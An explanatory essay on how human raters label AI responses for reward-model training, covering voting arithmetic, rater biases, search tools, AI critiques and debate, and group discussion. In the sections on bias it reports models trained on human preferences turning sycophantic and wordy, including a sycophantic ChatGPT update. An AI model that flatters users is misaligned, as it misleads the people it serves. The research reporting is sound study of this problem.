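The numbers 35, 21 and 7 count the ways to choose which four, five or six raters are right. The result for p = 0.7 is 87%. But if each rater is right only 40% of the time on an item, perhaps because the wrong response sounds more convincing, a majority of seven is right 29% of the time, less often than a single rater.

Real datasets contain both kinds of item, and an average hides the difference. Suppose raters are right 80% of the time on three-quarters of the items and 40% of the time on the rest. Their average accuracy is 70%, but votes help much less than they would if every item were equally hard:

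| Votes per item | 70% on every item | 40% on every item | Mixed items, 70% on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% | 76% |
| 7 | 87% | 29% | 80% |
| 11 | 92% | 25% | 80% |

In the mixed case, adding even more votes would lower accuracy back towards 75%, because the majority of a very large number of votes is almost always right on the easy items and almost always wrong on the misleading ones.

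The summarisation project tested votes of three raters on part of its data, and agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. The formula for three votes gives 81% if each rater is right 72% of the time. The shortfall could mean that the raters shared some mistakes, but the researchers' own labels were also unreliable, which could explain most of it. If the researchers' 73% agreement with one another means that they were right about 84% of the time, the formula predicts that a vote of three would match them 78% of the time.

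One of the project's examples shows how little a narrow majority can mean. In the original post, a woman worries that she will cry while trying on wedding dresses because she has no mother with her, and that crying might offend her future mother-in-law. Summary A wrongly describes her as having doubts about trying on dresses at all. The researchers thought summary B was entirely accurate but missed the essence of the post. Four raters chose A and three chose B. The researchers had picked a close case on purpose, but readers can't tell which cases are close from a dataset with one rating per item.

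### One rating each or several

Even where votes make labels more accurate, they may be a poor use of a training budget, because the same money could pay for ratings of more items. Suppose responses that name a cause are slightly better on average and would win 55% of comparisons if every judgement were right. A reward model has to detect this edge of 5 points. Labels that are right with probability p multiply the edge by 2p − 1, so with p = 0.7 it shrinks to 2 points and the responses win 52% of the time. Random variation in the win rate shrinks with the square root of the number of items. How clearly the edge stands out therefore depends on

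number of items × (2p − 1)²

With money for 21,000 ratings, the options compare as follows:

| Ratings per item | Items | Accuracy of the label | Items × (2p − 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21,000 | 70% | 3,360 |
| 3 | 7,000 | 78% | about 2,260 |
| 7 | 3,000 | 87% | about 1,680 |

If items are free, one rating per item is clearly best. If preparing an item costs as much as one rating, one and three ratings per item do about equally well. If it costs five times as much, for example because an expert has to write the prompt, seven ratings per item do better than one or three. Single ratings are therefore best suited to large supplies of cheap prompts, such as those that users have already written. This holds only if raters are right more often than not. If most of them favour the worse response, the model will learn to favour it too, whether each item gets one rating or several. This reasoning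 does not carry over to test sets, because errors in their labels directly affect the scores.

Some practical experience fits this reasoning. In the summarisation project, the reward model learned less from labels that raters were unsure about than from confident ones, but leaving out the uncertain labels made it worse. Dropping the raters who agreed less with the researchers didn't help either. OpenAI also found that extra comparisons on the same prompt can't replace more prompts. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the comparisons from each ranking into the training data as if they were separate, the reward model overfit after a single pass through the data, learning peculiarities of those examples and predicting new ones less well. They solved this by processing all the comparisons for a prompt together.

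The calculation also leaves out the use of repeated ratings to find careless raters. A developer can do this with a small pool of items that several raters share, while most items still get only one rating.

### Ordinary users as raters

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two responses and asks which is better. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, argue that users are the best judges of responses to their own prompts because they know what they meant and may know more about the subject than a hired rater. The InstructGPT raters had to work out from the text of the prompt what OpenAI's customers wanted. But users have no incentive to choose carefully, and a company can't easily check them with test questions or ask them to judge the same pair again.

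Cai and Li propose to generate the two responses with different models, one of which is better on average. If careful users would prefer the better model's response with probability μ, a given user picks it with probability

½ + η(μ − ½)

The number η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for someone who always chooses carefully. The company estimates η from each user's past choices and trains only on those of the more attentive users. Cai and Li report that this filtering improved the models.

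The method needs a lot of data when the models are similar. If μ is 0.6, a careful user picks the better model 60% of the time and a random clicker 50%. Over 100 comparisons, chance alone typically moves a user's rate by about 5 points, so even 100 comparisons leave some doubt. The company also needs to know μ, because a fully attentive user with μ = 0.6 picks the better model as often as a mostly careless one with μ = 1 and η = 0.2. In the simpler version of the method, μ is the same for everyone. Someone who consistently prefers the other model's shorter answers would be classed as inattentive, so the filter could remove users with unusual tastes along with random clickers.

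Arena's visitors also judge responses to their own prompts. Usually nobody else votes on the same pair, so the votes alone aren't enough to calculate inter-rater agreement. By Cai and Li's formula, if half of all votes are random, a model that careful visitors prefer 60% of the time will win 55% of its comparisons. Random votes narrow the gaps between models on a leaderboard but don't change their order, if such votes are equally common for every pair of models. A preference that most visitors share, such as for longer responses, can change the order.

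Letting people judge responses to their own prompts may also reward sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Lambert mentions a question, inspired by the AI researcher John Schulman, about whether someone else should do the judging to avoid this. The prompt wouldn't contain a separate judge's own opinions, so a response couldn't flatter them. But using separate judges would make it hard to collect ratings during a live conversation, which can't continue until somebody has chosen a response.

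### Length, confidence and flattery

Raters in the summarisation project gave higher scores to longer texts. For news articles, they scored both the dataset's reference summaries and the first three sentences of each article. The opening sentences averaged 6.23 out of 7 for overall quality and the reference summaries 5.54, but the openings were also about 50% longer, at 475 characters against 314. Each extra 100 characters was associated with a score 0.14 points higher among the reference summaries and 0.34 points higher among the openings. At those rates, length would account for between a third and four-fifths of the difference in scores.

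Some of this effect may not be bias. Under the guidelines, raters were supposed to reward summaries that covered the important information, and longer summaries often cover more of it. To isolate a bias, researchers would have to lengthen summaries without adding information and see whether the scores still rose.

The evidence on confident tone is less direct. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web addresses that didn't work, though they could have checked them. Anthropic also tested its reward model on pairs designed so that one response was better. In the three cases where the model was most confidently wrong, it preferred a polished but misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance. When the prompt asked how US presidential elections work, for example, it strongly favoured a fluent explanation with wrong numbers, including a total of 270 electors instead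 of 538, over a response that apologised for not knowing and suggested a Google search.

This example doesn't isolate the effect of confidence, because the honest response was also useless. In addition, people wrote both responses, while the reward model had been trained only on text written by models. OpenAI instructed its raters to reward uncertainty, and InstructGPT then hedged too much, which suggests that guidelines can lead raters to favor caution over confidence.

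In *PRISM-X*, a follow-up to PRISM, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the original participants two years later. They had trained two versions of a small Llama model on the PRISM scores, one on everyone's pooled scores and one that also adapted to each person. Without knowing which was which, participants talked to both versions, the original model, and one that received a description of the participant in its prompt. They preferred the two trained versions, and the personal one was only marginally better than the pooled one.

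Training had also made the models more sycophantic, more inclined to seek a relationship with the user, and wordier, even though the PRISM responses had a 50-word limit. Kirk and colleagues warn that people reward these traits in short tests, although the traits may do harm in the long run. The experiment doesn't show how much of the preference for the trained models came from flattery and how much from better answers. The same doubt applies to user feedback in products, including the thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI used for its sycophantic ChatGPT update.

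Lambert writes that raters also put too much weight on the beginning of a response and favour certain kinds of formatting. He considers biases towards length and formatting easier to detect and correct in training than sycophancy, which reflects human weaknesses that developers may not think to mention in their guidelines.

### The case for single ratings

Models trained mostly on single ratings have nevertheless improved a great deal. Raters preferred outputs from the largest InstructGPT model to those from GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt with examples. Raters who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. InstructGPT also made up facts less often in tasks such as summarising a supplied text, so the improvement was not limited to pleasing raters.

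The reward model's accuracy also held up almost as well for people whose ratings were not used in training. Ouyang and colleagues divided the raters into five groups and trained models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of raters in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of raters in the remaining group 69.6% of the time.

Anthropic's results show that ratings with low agreement can still be useful. Its researchers agreed with crowdworkers on only about 63% of comparisons, but slightly more often with the reward model trained on those crowdworkers' choices. On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the reward model picked the better response 86% of the time, while another team had reported an average human score of 75%. Training combines judgements of many similar prompts, so it can average out individual mistakes much as a vote does,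 even if each pair is rated only once.

Averaging ratings works best when raters' mistakes are unrelated. People who work alone can't persuade one another, so one person's misreading affects only that person's ratings.

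## Giving raters information before they judge

Informed raters still judge alone, but they receive information beyond the prompt and the responses. Groups that deliberate usually receive such information too, so researchers need to know the effect of information alone before they credit an improvement to discussion.

### Kinds of material

A rater judging responses to the prompt about physically disciplining a pet could get several kinds of help. Worked examples, which are pairs of responses that someone has already judged, with reasons, mainly teach her what the developer means by "better". A search tool lets her look up how animals react to being hit. A source document, such as guidance from a veterinary association, saves her the search, but it means someone else chose the source. She could also get a description of what the prompt asks for, for example that the user wants to stop bad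 behaviour and that a good response should be safe to follow. A model can also write a critique of a response, or two models can each argue for a different response.

These aids differ in how much of the judging they leave to the rater. A rater with a search tool still does all the judging herself, but one given a critique that ends in a verdict can simply agree with it.

The evidence on worked examples is indirect. *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues, 2021) cites a study in which two 75-minute training sessions improved how university students searched for evidence and reasoned about it. Researchers have tested the other aids more directly.

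### Descriptions and tools in Skywork-Reward-V2

The company Skywork AI built a set of reward models from public preference data, which it first had people and language models check. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, describe an ablation of the human part, meaning an experiment that takes away pieces of a procedure to see what each contributes. They compared three conditions:

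- Raters saw only the conversation and the two responses.
- Raters also saw "preference attributes" written by a language model. These gave the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, which qualities a user would want, and a guideline for judging that particular pair.
- Raters followed the full protocol, which added rules for each type of task and allowed search engines and language models as assistants. Raters had to search when checking facts, and had to get a language model to run code when judging whether it worked. They were not allowed to leave the decision to a model.

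The same raters worked in all three conditions. To keep them from remembering pairs, the researchers used a different set of pairs each time, with a similar mix of tasks, objectivity and controversy. Before the experiment, they trained a reward model on each set and found that the scores differed by at most 0.6 points. They then measured how much each kind of checking improved an existing reward model:

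| What raters had | Average benchmark score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, before the new data | 71.0 | |
| Conversation and responses only | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Preference attributes as well | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Full protocol | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The full protocol scored 2.1 points higher than the attributes alone, far more than the 0.6 points by which the sets could differ anyway. The evidence for the attributes is weaker because they added just 0.7 points, and Liu and colleagues give only one score per condition. The same raters worked in every condition, so differences between raters can't explain the gains, but practice could if they worked through the conditions in this order.

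The result is unlikely to come from raters passing on their AI assistants' opinions, because the score rose by only 0.1 points when language models filtered the data alone. Copying could explain the result only if the assistants were much better than those models. A more serious limitation is that several of the benchmarks test mathematics, code or factual knowledge, where looking things up should help most, so the experiment provides much less evidence about whether tools help raters choose the better of two poems.

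### Crowdworkers who looked for evidence

Resnick and colleagues measured the judgements rather than a model trained on them. They asked workers on Mechanical Turk to rate how misleading news articles were on a scale from 1 to 7. One group only read the article. A second group also had to search for evidence and paste in the best link they found. Instead of searching, a third group reviewed up to four of the second group's links: the most popular among liberals, among moderates, among conservatives, and overall. In each condition, 18 liberals, 18 moderates and 18 conservatives rated each of 368 articles. Four journalists also rated the articles.

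For the last three rows of the table, the researchers checked how well the average rating from a panel of workers predicted one journalist's rating. They compared this with how well one, two or three other journalists predicted it.

| | Article only | Own search | Others' links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among workers (intraclass correlation) | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Correlation between liberal and conservative averages | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
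| Correlation between one worker and one journalist | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Workers needed to match one journalist | 7.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Workers needed to match two journalists | more than 54 | 7.1 | 13.6 |
| Workers needed to match three journalists | more than 54 | 15.2 | more than 54 |

Seven or eight workers who had searched for evidence matched two journalists, but even 54 workers without evidence did not. Evidence apparently removed some of the mistakes that workers shared, and adding more votes can't remove shared mistakes.

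The last two columns show why agreement is a poor guide to quality. Workers who reviewed the same links agreed with one another more than those who searched for themselves, but large panels of these workers predicted the journalists' judgements less well. Resnick and colleagues suspect that seeing the same links led workers to make the same mistakes. The two methods were about equally good with a single rating per article, but letting people search on their own was better with five or more.

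The workers who searched may also have been more capable already. Only 28% of those assigned to search passed the qualification task, which was harder for them, compared with 41% of those who only read the article. The third group is easier to compare with the first because 39% of them passed, and they also did better than the first group. The journalists also had to search for evidence, so some of their agreement with the searchers could come from finding the same pages.

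Evidence narrowed the partisan gap mostly on political articles. For 109 political articles from one of the two collections, the correlation between liberal and conservative averages rose from 0.69 to 0.81 when raters searched for evidence and to 0.79 when they were given others' links. It hardly changed for the second collection. Raters didn't talk to anyone during the experiment, so discussion isn't necessary to bring liberals and conservatives closer together on questions like these.

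### Critiques and evidence from a model

Letting every rater search takes time, but a model can do some of the searching and checking. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's critiques. Finding more flaws doesn't guarantee better comparisons, though, because a critique can make the better of two responses look like the worse one.

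*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested which parts of a model's help are useful. Raters recruited through Prolific judged whether sentences from Gemini's responses were accurate, and the researchers compared their answers with labels from more careful human raters. An AI fact-checker had already searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning, and given a verdict with a confidence level. The analysis focused on 280 sentences about which the fact-checker was unsure, and its verdicts on these were right only 60.5% of the time.

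Ten separate groups of raters saw different parts of the fact-checker's output, or none of it. Raters without help made errors on 30.7% of the sentences. Those who saw only the search results and quotations made errors on 26.7%, the only statistically significant improvement from any kind of help.

Search results without quotations made no measurable difference whether the fact-checker was right or wrong, so raters may have ignored them. Raters relied too much on a verdict when it came with reasoning or a confidence level. When the fact-checker was right, raters who saw its quotations, reasoning and verdict made errors 14% of the time, compared with 28.7% for raters without help. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters without help. Quotations alone lowered the error rate from 28.7% to 20.7% when the fact-checker was right, and did no measurable harm when it was wrong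 (36.0%, compared with 38.5% without help).

Evidence also combined well with voting. In a later round, the majority vote of raters who saw the quotations was right on 84.5% of these sentences, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote of unaided raters in the first round. However, some of the raters had more practice by the later round.

With practice, the accuracy of unaided individuals across all 1,918 sentences rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in a later one. By then the quotations no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and showing raters the fact-checker's full output with its confidence made them less accurate than having no help. An aid that helps new raters may no longer help them after some months on the job.

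### Opposing arguments

A critique gives raters one side of an argument, while a debate adds a second model to argue the other side. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 people judge factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views on the subject and half were sceptical. In some sessions, a single AI adviser argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong about half the time. In others, two AI debaters argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the participant could ask them questions.

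The error rate fell from 36.8% to 29.9% after a debate, but rose from 38.6% to 40.0% after a session with one adviser. The small overall change with the adviser hides how often participants changed their minds. Of those who started with the wrong answer and heard the adviser argue for the right one, 74.7% switched, as did 50.7% of those who started with the right answer and heard the adviser argue for the wrong one. One-sided help is therefore useful only if the adviser is usually right, and a developer who could be sure of that would need the rater less.

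Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar result in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and little-known topics in science and technology. The error rate fell from 58.7% to 42.4% among people who read a debate. With a single adviser, it rose from 48.8% to 51.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the researchers had arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the general topic, and the debate group did worse than chance at first. Random guessing would give an error rate of 50%, so about half of the group's improvement could have come from just making people doubt their false beliefs.

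Debate brought no improvement in the DeepMind experiment, where each side made its case only once and couldn't answer the other. Raters may need to see an argument challenged before they can tell that it is weak, although the experiments also differed in their models, questions and people.

### Framing and copying

Whoever selects the material can decide the outcome. A packet of veterinary research makes the pet prompt a question about animal welfare, while a packet of company policies makes it one about compliance. The guidelines that a model wrote for each pair in the Skywork data carry the same risk. A guideline that a good response must not describe physical punishment in effect determines which response wins. This is acceptable when raters stand in for the developer, who is entitled to set the criterion, but not when they are supposed to represent the public.

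One remedy is to let people with different views choose the material, as Resnick and colleagues did with their links. Organisers of deliberative polls try to balance their briefing material for the same reason. Another is to let raters search for themselves, which also makes it less likely that the same page will mislead them all.

The other danger is that raters copy what they are shown. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), crowdworkers labelled the themes in excerpts from conversations, for example about why people in New York had decided to get vaccinated. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. The majority chose 40% of GPT-4's suggested labels when workers could not see the suggestions, and between 81% and 87% when they could, depending on how the suggestions were displayed. Telling workers that the suggestions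 came from an AI made little difference. Workers who saw suggestions felt more confident but were no faster.

Some of the increase may be legitimate, since a suggestion can draw attention to a theme that a worker would have overlooked. But the labels no longer provide an independent test of the model. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4's agreement with the majority labels was 0.47 when people had worked without suggestions and 0.79 when they had seen them. The model hadn't changed, and its score improved because its own suggestions had shaped the labels. The suggestions also affected what a researcher would conclude about the conversations. For example, the label for people who based their vaccination decisions on data was applied to 19 excerpts with suggestions, up from 4 without them.

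A shared critique may narrow the range of opinions in the same way. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes four people who rated a scientific paper on the basis of one AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The conference's original ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are weak evidence, but someone who saw only the ratings based on the critique would not guess that a reader might give the paper a 3 or an 8.

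The results at DeepMind suggest showing raters the evidence but withholding the verdict, as a precaution. Jain and colleagues also cite research in which people relied less on an AI's advice if they had to make their own decision first. Having raters answer first also lets the developer see who changed their mind and in which direction.

Developers can also plant mistakes in the AI's help to see whether raters notice. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewing an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They often recognised an error without changing their own rating, so both are worth checking. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who were more negative about AI corrected a model's labels more often. They made some unnecessary corrections but were more accurate overall. For test sets, it is safest to give raters no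 help from the model under test.

### Separating information from discussion

To find out how much discussion adds to information, researchers can randomly assign raters to four conditions: information, discussion, both, or neither. Suppose the raters' individual judgements had the following accuracy (the numbers are invented).

| | No discussion | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| No added information | 70% | 75% |
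| Added information | 79% | 80% |

A study that compared only the 70% with the 80% would find a gain of 10 points and might credit it to deliberation. In fact, information alone accounts for 9 of them. Discussion is worth 5 points to raters without information but only 1 point to raters who have it. The difference between these two effects is called the interaction:

(80 − 79) − (75 − 70) = −4

A negative interaction means that the effects of information and discussion partly overlap, for instance because raters tell one another facts they could have read. A positive interaction would mean that raters need the facts before they can have a useful discussion.

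Comparing raters who discuss with raters who work alone is fair only if the conditions are otherwise alike. Raters who expect a discussion may read more carefully, so those who work alone should have the same amount of time and write down their reasons. Everyone should give an individual judgement at the end, and researchers must analyse each group as a unit because its members' judgements are no longer independent.

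Among studies using questions that have a right answer, the one by Carro and colleagues comes closest to this design. In one of their conditions, participants judged a claim before reading the debate, after reading it, and again after discussing it for 3 to 10 minutes in groups of two to four with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 52.0%, then 63.0%, then 62.2%. Accuracy rose only after they read the debate, and the increase was not statistically significant in this condition after correction for multiple tests. The discussions were short, and people who have already answered the same question twice may be reluctant to change their answer.

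Studies of political opinion have found larger effects of discussion. In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010) ran an experiment inside a deliberative poll in and around New Haven, Connecticut. Half of the participants discussed sharing tax revenue between towns and then expanding an airport, and the other half discussed the topics in the opposite order. After the first session, everyone had received the briefing material but only half had discussed each topic. According to J-PAL's summary of the study, *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, discussion caused most of the change in opinion on revenue sharing, which few participants had thought about, and had a smaller effect on opinion about the airport, which participants had already heard a lot about.

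O'Malley, Farrell and Suiter (2020), in *Does talking matter?*, compared members of an Irish citizens' assembly with people who received the same information but didn't discuss it, and also found that discussion had a separate effect. This was a quasi-experiment, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

These results don't contradict those of Carro and colleagues, because opinions can change without improving. In *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, Mallinson and Hatemi (2018) tried to separate the reasons people changed their opinions during a discussion about a charged political issue. They report that 33% of participants in the treatment group changed their opinion because other people presented the information to them. Another 10% responded only to the information, and 10% only to social pressure.

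The New Haven and Irish studies compare two groups of informed people, one that talked and one that didn't. Resnick and colleagues compare informed and uninformed people, none of whom talked. Neither these studies nor the one by Carro and colleagues includes a group that talked without receiving any material. Such a group would show whether raters can supply one another with the missing facts. If they can, a developer wouldn't need to prepare any material.

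## Having raters discuss questions that have a right answer

Crowdsourcing researchers have studied groups that discuss a question without receiving any new material. The workers got the question and some rules, and had to supply the arguments themselves. They decided, for example, whether a sentence implies that someone lived in a particular country, or what breed a dog was, rather than comparing responses from language models. These questions have a right answer, so the researchers could check whether discussion made the workers more accurate or only made them agree more.

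### Vote, discuss, revote

Most of the experiments follow roughly the same steps:

1. Each rater answers alone, and the software stores the answer.
2. Raters give their reasons, for instance by citing a rule or marking the words that decided the matter.
3. They see one another's answers and reasons and respond to them.
4. Each rater answers again in private, and may keep the original answer.
5. The organiser combines the revotes, usually by majority.

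A larger group is more likely to include someone who knows the answer, but that person may be outnumbered, which can't happen in a pair. If 30% of raters know the answer, a pair will include at least one of them 51% of the time and a group of five 83% of the time.

The exchange can be written, live, or both. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) used a live text chat in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*. They chose text over voice partly because earlier research suggested that tone of voice and a lack of anonymity can bias a group's decision. Workers appeared under pseudonyms such as "Joyful Joliot", so they could address one another without knowing who anyone was.

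An organiser also has to decide whether the group must agree. Schaekermann and colleagues cite research on juries in which requiring unanimity led to more conflict, more changes of mind and greater confidence in the verdict. Because greater confidence is good only if the verdict is right, they let each worker vote again separately and added a third option, "irresolvable".

### Reading one counterargument

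In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues (2016) tested a written exchange on Mechanical Turk in which workers decided whether a sentence showed that a person had lived in a place, according to official guidelines. One sentence said that Bush and his secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, had little interest in compromise proposals that the United States ought to press. It didn't call Bush the president or say where he lived. The guidelines count anyone who has held national office as having lived in that country, and one worker argued that a man with a secretary of state must be a national leader. Another objected that Bush might have led some other country in the negotiations.

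In MicroTalk, the first worker on each side of a question writes a justification. Later workers who give the opposite answer read that justification and can change their minds. The workers don't have to be online at the same time, but they can't reply to each other.

In a preliminary test, 51 workers who only answered the questions were right 59% of the time. Another 116 also justified their answers and then read a counterargument. They were right 66% of the time before reading it and 71% afterwards. More than half of the difference between the groups therefore came from having to give reasons, or from a difference in who took part, which Drapeau and colleagues couldn't rule out.

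The researchers then compared the complete system with voting at equal budgets of up to $1.20 per question. MicroTalk reached 84% accuracy, compared with 58% for a majority vote and 64% for a statistical method that gives more weight to workers who seem reliable. Paying for more votes didn't help, because the result settled after three or four votes and was often wrong.

MicroTalk worked well only with carefully chosen workers. In an early prototype, almost as many workers gave up a right answer because of a bad argument as gave up a wrong answer because of a good one. Drapeau and colleagues therefore kept only workers whose own justifications scored highly on a test of reading difficulty. These workers were right 78% of the time after reconsidering, compared with 71% for all workers. At 30 cents a question, MicroTalk without the filter did only about as well as voting.

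The researchers also wrote some counterarguments themselves, which were better written than the workers'. Workers changed their answers 46% of the time after reading one of these, compared with 20% after reading one by another worker. About the same proportion of changes ended on the right answer in both cases.

The choice of sentences may also have raised accuracy. Drapeau and colleagues started with the 25 that earlier workers had found hardest and used the 20 for which the right answer was yes. Accuracy would therefore have gone up if reading arguments made people more willing to say yes, whatever the merits.

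### How one rater can overturn a majority

If raters vote without discussion, six who overlook the rule about national office can outvote the one who notices it. In a discussion, she can point to the rule and the others can check it. But a rater who is wrong can also be persuasive, so discussion will sometimes overturn a correct majority.

Suppose three raters each answer correctly with probability p. If they split, a lone rater who is right wins over the other two with probability s, and a lone rater who is wrong does so with probability t. Otherwise the majority prevails. Discussion then gains on groups with one right member and loses on groups with two:

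gain over a majority vote = 3p(1 − p)² × s − 3p²(1 − p) × t

This is positive only if

s / t > p / (1 − p)

If raters are right 80% of the time, a dissenter who is right has to be more than four times as persuasive as one who is wrong, because most lone dissenters are wrong. If raters are right only 40% of the time, even equal persuasiveness would help. Here are the results if s is 60% and t is 20%:

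| Each rater is right | Majority vote of three | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 55% |
| 60% | 65% | 73% |
| 80% | 90% | 88% |
| 90% | 97% | 94% |

With these numbers, discussion improves on voting only where individual accuracy is below 75%. Discussion will therefore look better in an experiment on unusually hard questions than it would on ordinary work. The calculation assumes that arguments are equally persuasive on easy and hard questions. In practice, right answers may be easier to defend when the question is easy, which would reduce the losses in the last two rows.

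### Live argument

MicroTalk doesn't let workers say why they find a counterargument unconvincing. In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) put workers who disagreed into a live chat so they could respond to each other's reasoning. They trained workers both to do the task and to recognise a good argument, and gave each rule in the guidelines a short name that was easy to cite. Workers could end a chat when they agreed or thought they never would.

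The researchers compared Cicero with their own version of MicroTalk, using MicroTalk's 20 sentences and three more. Accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points among workers who chatted, who took part in batches of 9, 16 and 13, and by 6.8 points among 12 workers who read a counterargument. The workers who chatted spent an average of 225 seconds on each dispute, compared with 14 for those who read, though some of this was waiting. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of arguing interactively from the effect of spending a few more minutes on each dispute.

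The most impressive result comes from a word puzzle based on the game Codenames, where accuracy rose from 66.7% before discussion to 98.8% afterwards. Workers had to find a word related to at least one positive clue but to none of the negative ones. In a training example, the candidates are "business", "card" and "knot", the positive clues are "suit" and "tie", and the negative clues are "corporation" and "speed". "Card" is the best answer, since "business" is related to "corporation" and a knot is a unit of speed.

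Twelve workers each answered seven of these puzzles, so 98.8% corresponds to one wrong answer out of 84. The experiment had no comparison group. Workers could also discuss the same puzzle with several partners and pass on what they had heard. One told a partner that she had first chosen "window", but that someone else's explanation of "bridge" had made sense. Twelve right answers to a puzzle may therefore come from one person who solved it.

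Chen and colleagues read the chats to find out why workers changed their answers. They attributed 79% of changes on the sentence task and 55% on the puzzles to a convincing argument, and another 18% and 17%, respectively, to learning how the task worked. The remaining 28% on the puzzles came from agreeing on what a word meant, which hardly ever happened on the sentence task.

In *Working in Pairs*, Ho and Yin (2018) ran larger experiments and randomly assigned workers to discuss or not. Workers judged whether a photograph showed a Siberian husky or a malamute (388 workers), read licence plates in photographs (382) or transcribed five seconds of speech (250). Everyone accepted a job with four independent tasks and two discussion tasks, and only the order differed, so people who disliked talking had no reason to avoid one version. In discussion tasks, each pair answered separately, saw each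 other's answers and chatted for two minutes before giving final answers.

Discussion reduced errors in all three tasks. In the dog task, the majority vote was wrong about 20% of the time when workers had not discussed the photographs, however many votes the researchers added. Using answers given after discussion reduced this to about 10%. Workers who expected a partner spent 21 seconds on their first answers to the dog photographs, instead of 16, but these answers were not significantly more accurate. The prospect of a discussion improved first answers only in the audio task.

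The benefit didn't carry over to later work. When the same people then did similar tasks alone, they were no more accurate than workers who had not yet discussed anything. In a follow-up about the nutritional content of meals, later answers improved only if the new questions involved the same concept and an expert had explained the earlier ones. Ho and Yin attribute that improvement to the expert. Chen and colleagues also found no significant gain on later questions. A developer therefore can't count on discussion to improve the single ratings that follow.

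### Which disagreements discussion resolves

Schaekermann and colleagues compared a task with clear rules to one without. In the first, workers labelled sentences about where someone had lived or died, similar to those in MicroTalk. In the second, they judged whether Amazon product reviews were sarcastic. Each of the 316 workers labelled ten texts alone, and the software then formed groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. Each group had two rounds of chat, after which its members voted again privately.

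The researchers could measure accuracy for 25 sentences that had reference labels. In two small comparison groups, 24 workers only reconsidered their answers, and 26 also saw how others had voted but couldn't talk to them. The workers who talked became measurably more accurate, but neither comparison group did. So workers can give one another useful arguments even when the organiser provides no new evidence. The researchers excluded answers that workers had changed to "irresolvable", which may have made the revotes look slightly better by removing difficult cases.

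To see which disputes ended in agreement, Schaekermann and colleagues took the ten most ambiguous texts from each task and had up to 16 groups discuss each one. Groups were no less likely to resolve a dispute about sarcasm than one about the sentences. Workers' explanations for the dispute predicted the outcome better. Other things being equal, if all members of a group said the answer depended on personal taste, the odds of resolving the dispute were about a ninth of what they were if none did. If they all blamed a vague definition or contradictory evidence, the odds were about a quarter of what they were if none did.

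These explanations are less useful for prediction than they appear, because workers chose them after discussing the question and voting again. Workers who had failed to agree may have concluded that the question was a matter of taste. An organiser deciding which disputes to discuss would need explanations that raters give before the discussion.

Groups that agreed were more likely to be right if they had blamed missing context and less likely if they had said the question needed expertise. Groups in which everyone wrote about the same amount resolved fewer disputes and were less often right when they did. Perhaps equal participation often meant that both sides were repeating themselves, whereas a decisive argument from one person left the others with little to add.

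Schaekermann and colleagues also report that their procedure discouraged groupthink, because groups split two to one were no more likely to end up with the majority's answer than not. But they counted unresolved disputes together with disputes that the dissenter won, so we can tell that dissenters often held out but not how often they persuaded anyone.

Disagreement can also reveal a fault in the question. In 2017, Chang, Amershi and Kamar built Revolt, a system in which, as Ho and Yin describe it, workers vote, explain and then categorise. One purpose is to collect arguments that can serve as guidelines for later workers. If raters of the pet prompt understand "better" in different ways, the developer can define the word in one sentence of the guidelines, and thousands of other raters won't need to discuss it.

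### How groups go wrong

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues let people revise their estimates of factual quantities after learning what others had estimated. The estimates moved closer together but did not become more accurate as a whole. An organiser who measured only inter-rater agreement would have thought the procedure was working.

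People in that experiment saw one another's numbers but not their reasons. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) point out in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* that much of the research on social influence has this limitation. People who see only a number can copy it but can't check the reasoning behind it. The 26 workers who saw how others had voted on the sentences, and didn't improve, were in a similar position.

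Discussion doesn't guarantee that the useful facts will come up, however. Psychologists have studied this with hidden profile problems, in which group members hold different pieces of information and can find the best answer only by combining them. Groups tend to spend their time discussing information that every member already has.

Suppose three raters compare two responses to a request for code. All three notice that response A has a clearer explanation and a tidier layout than response B, and each finds a different bug in A. Each rater counts two merits against one bug and prefers A, so the vote for A is unanimous. If they shared what they had found, they would count three bugs against two merits and choose B. A procedure that sends only disputed items to discussion would miss this case, because the raters agree.

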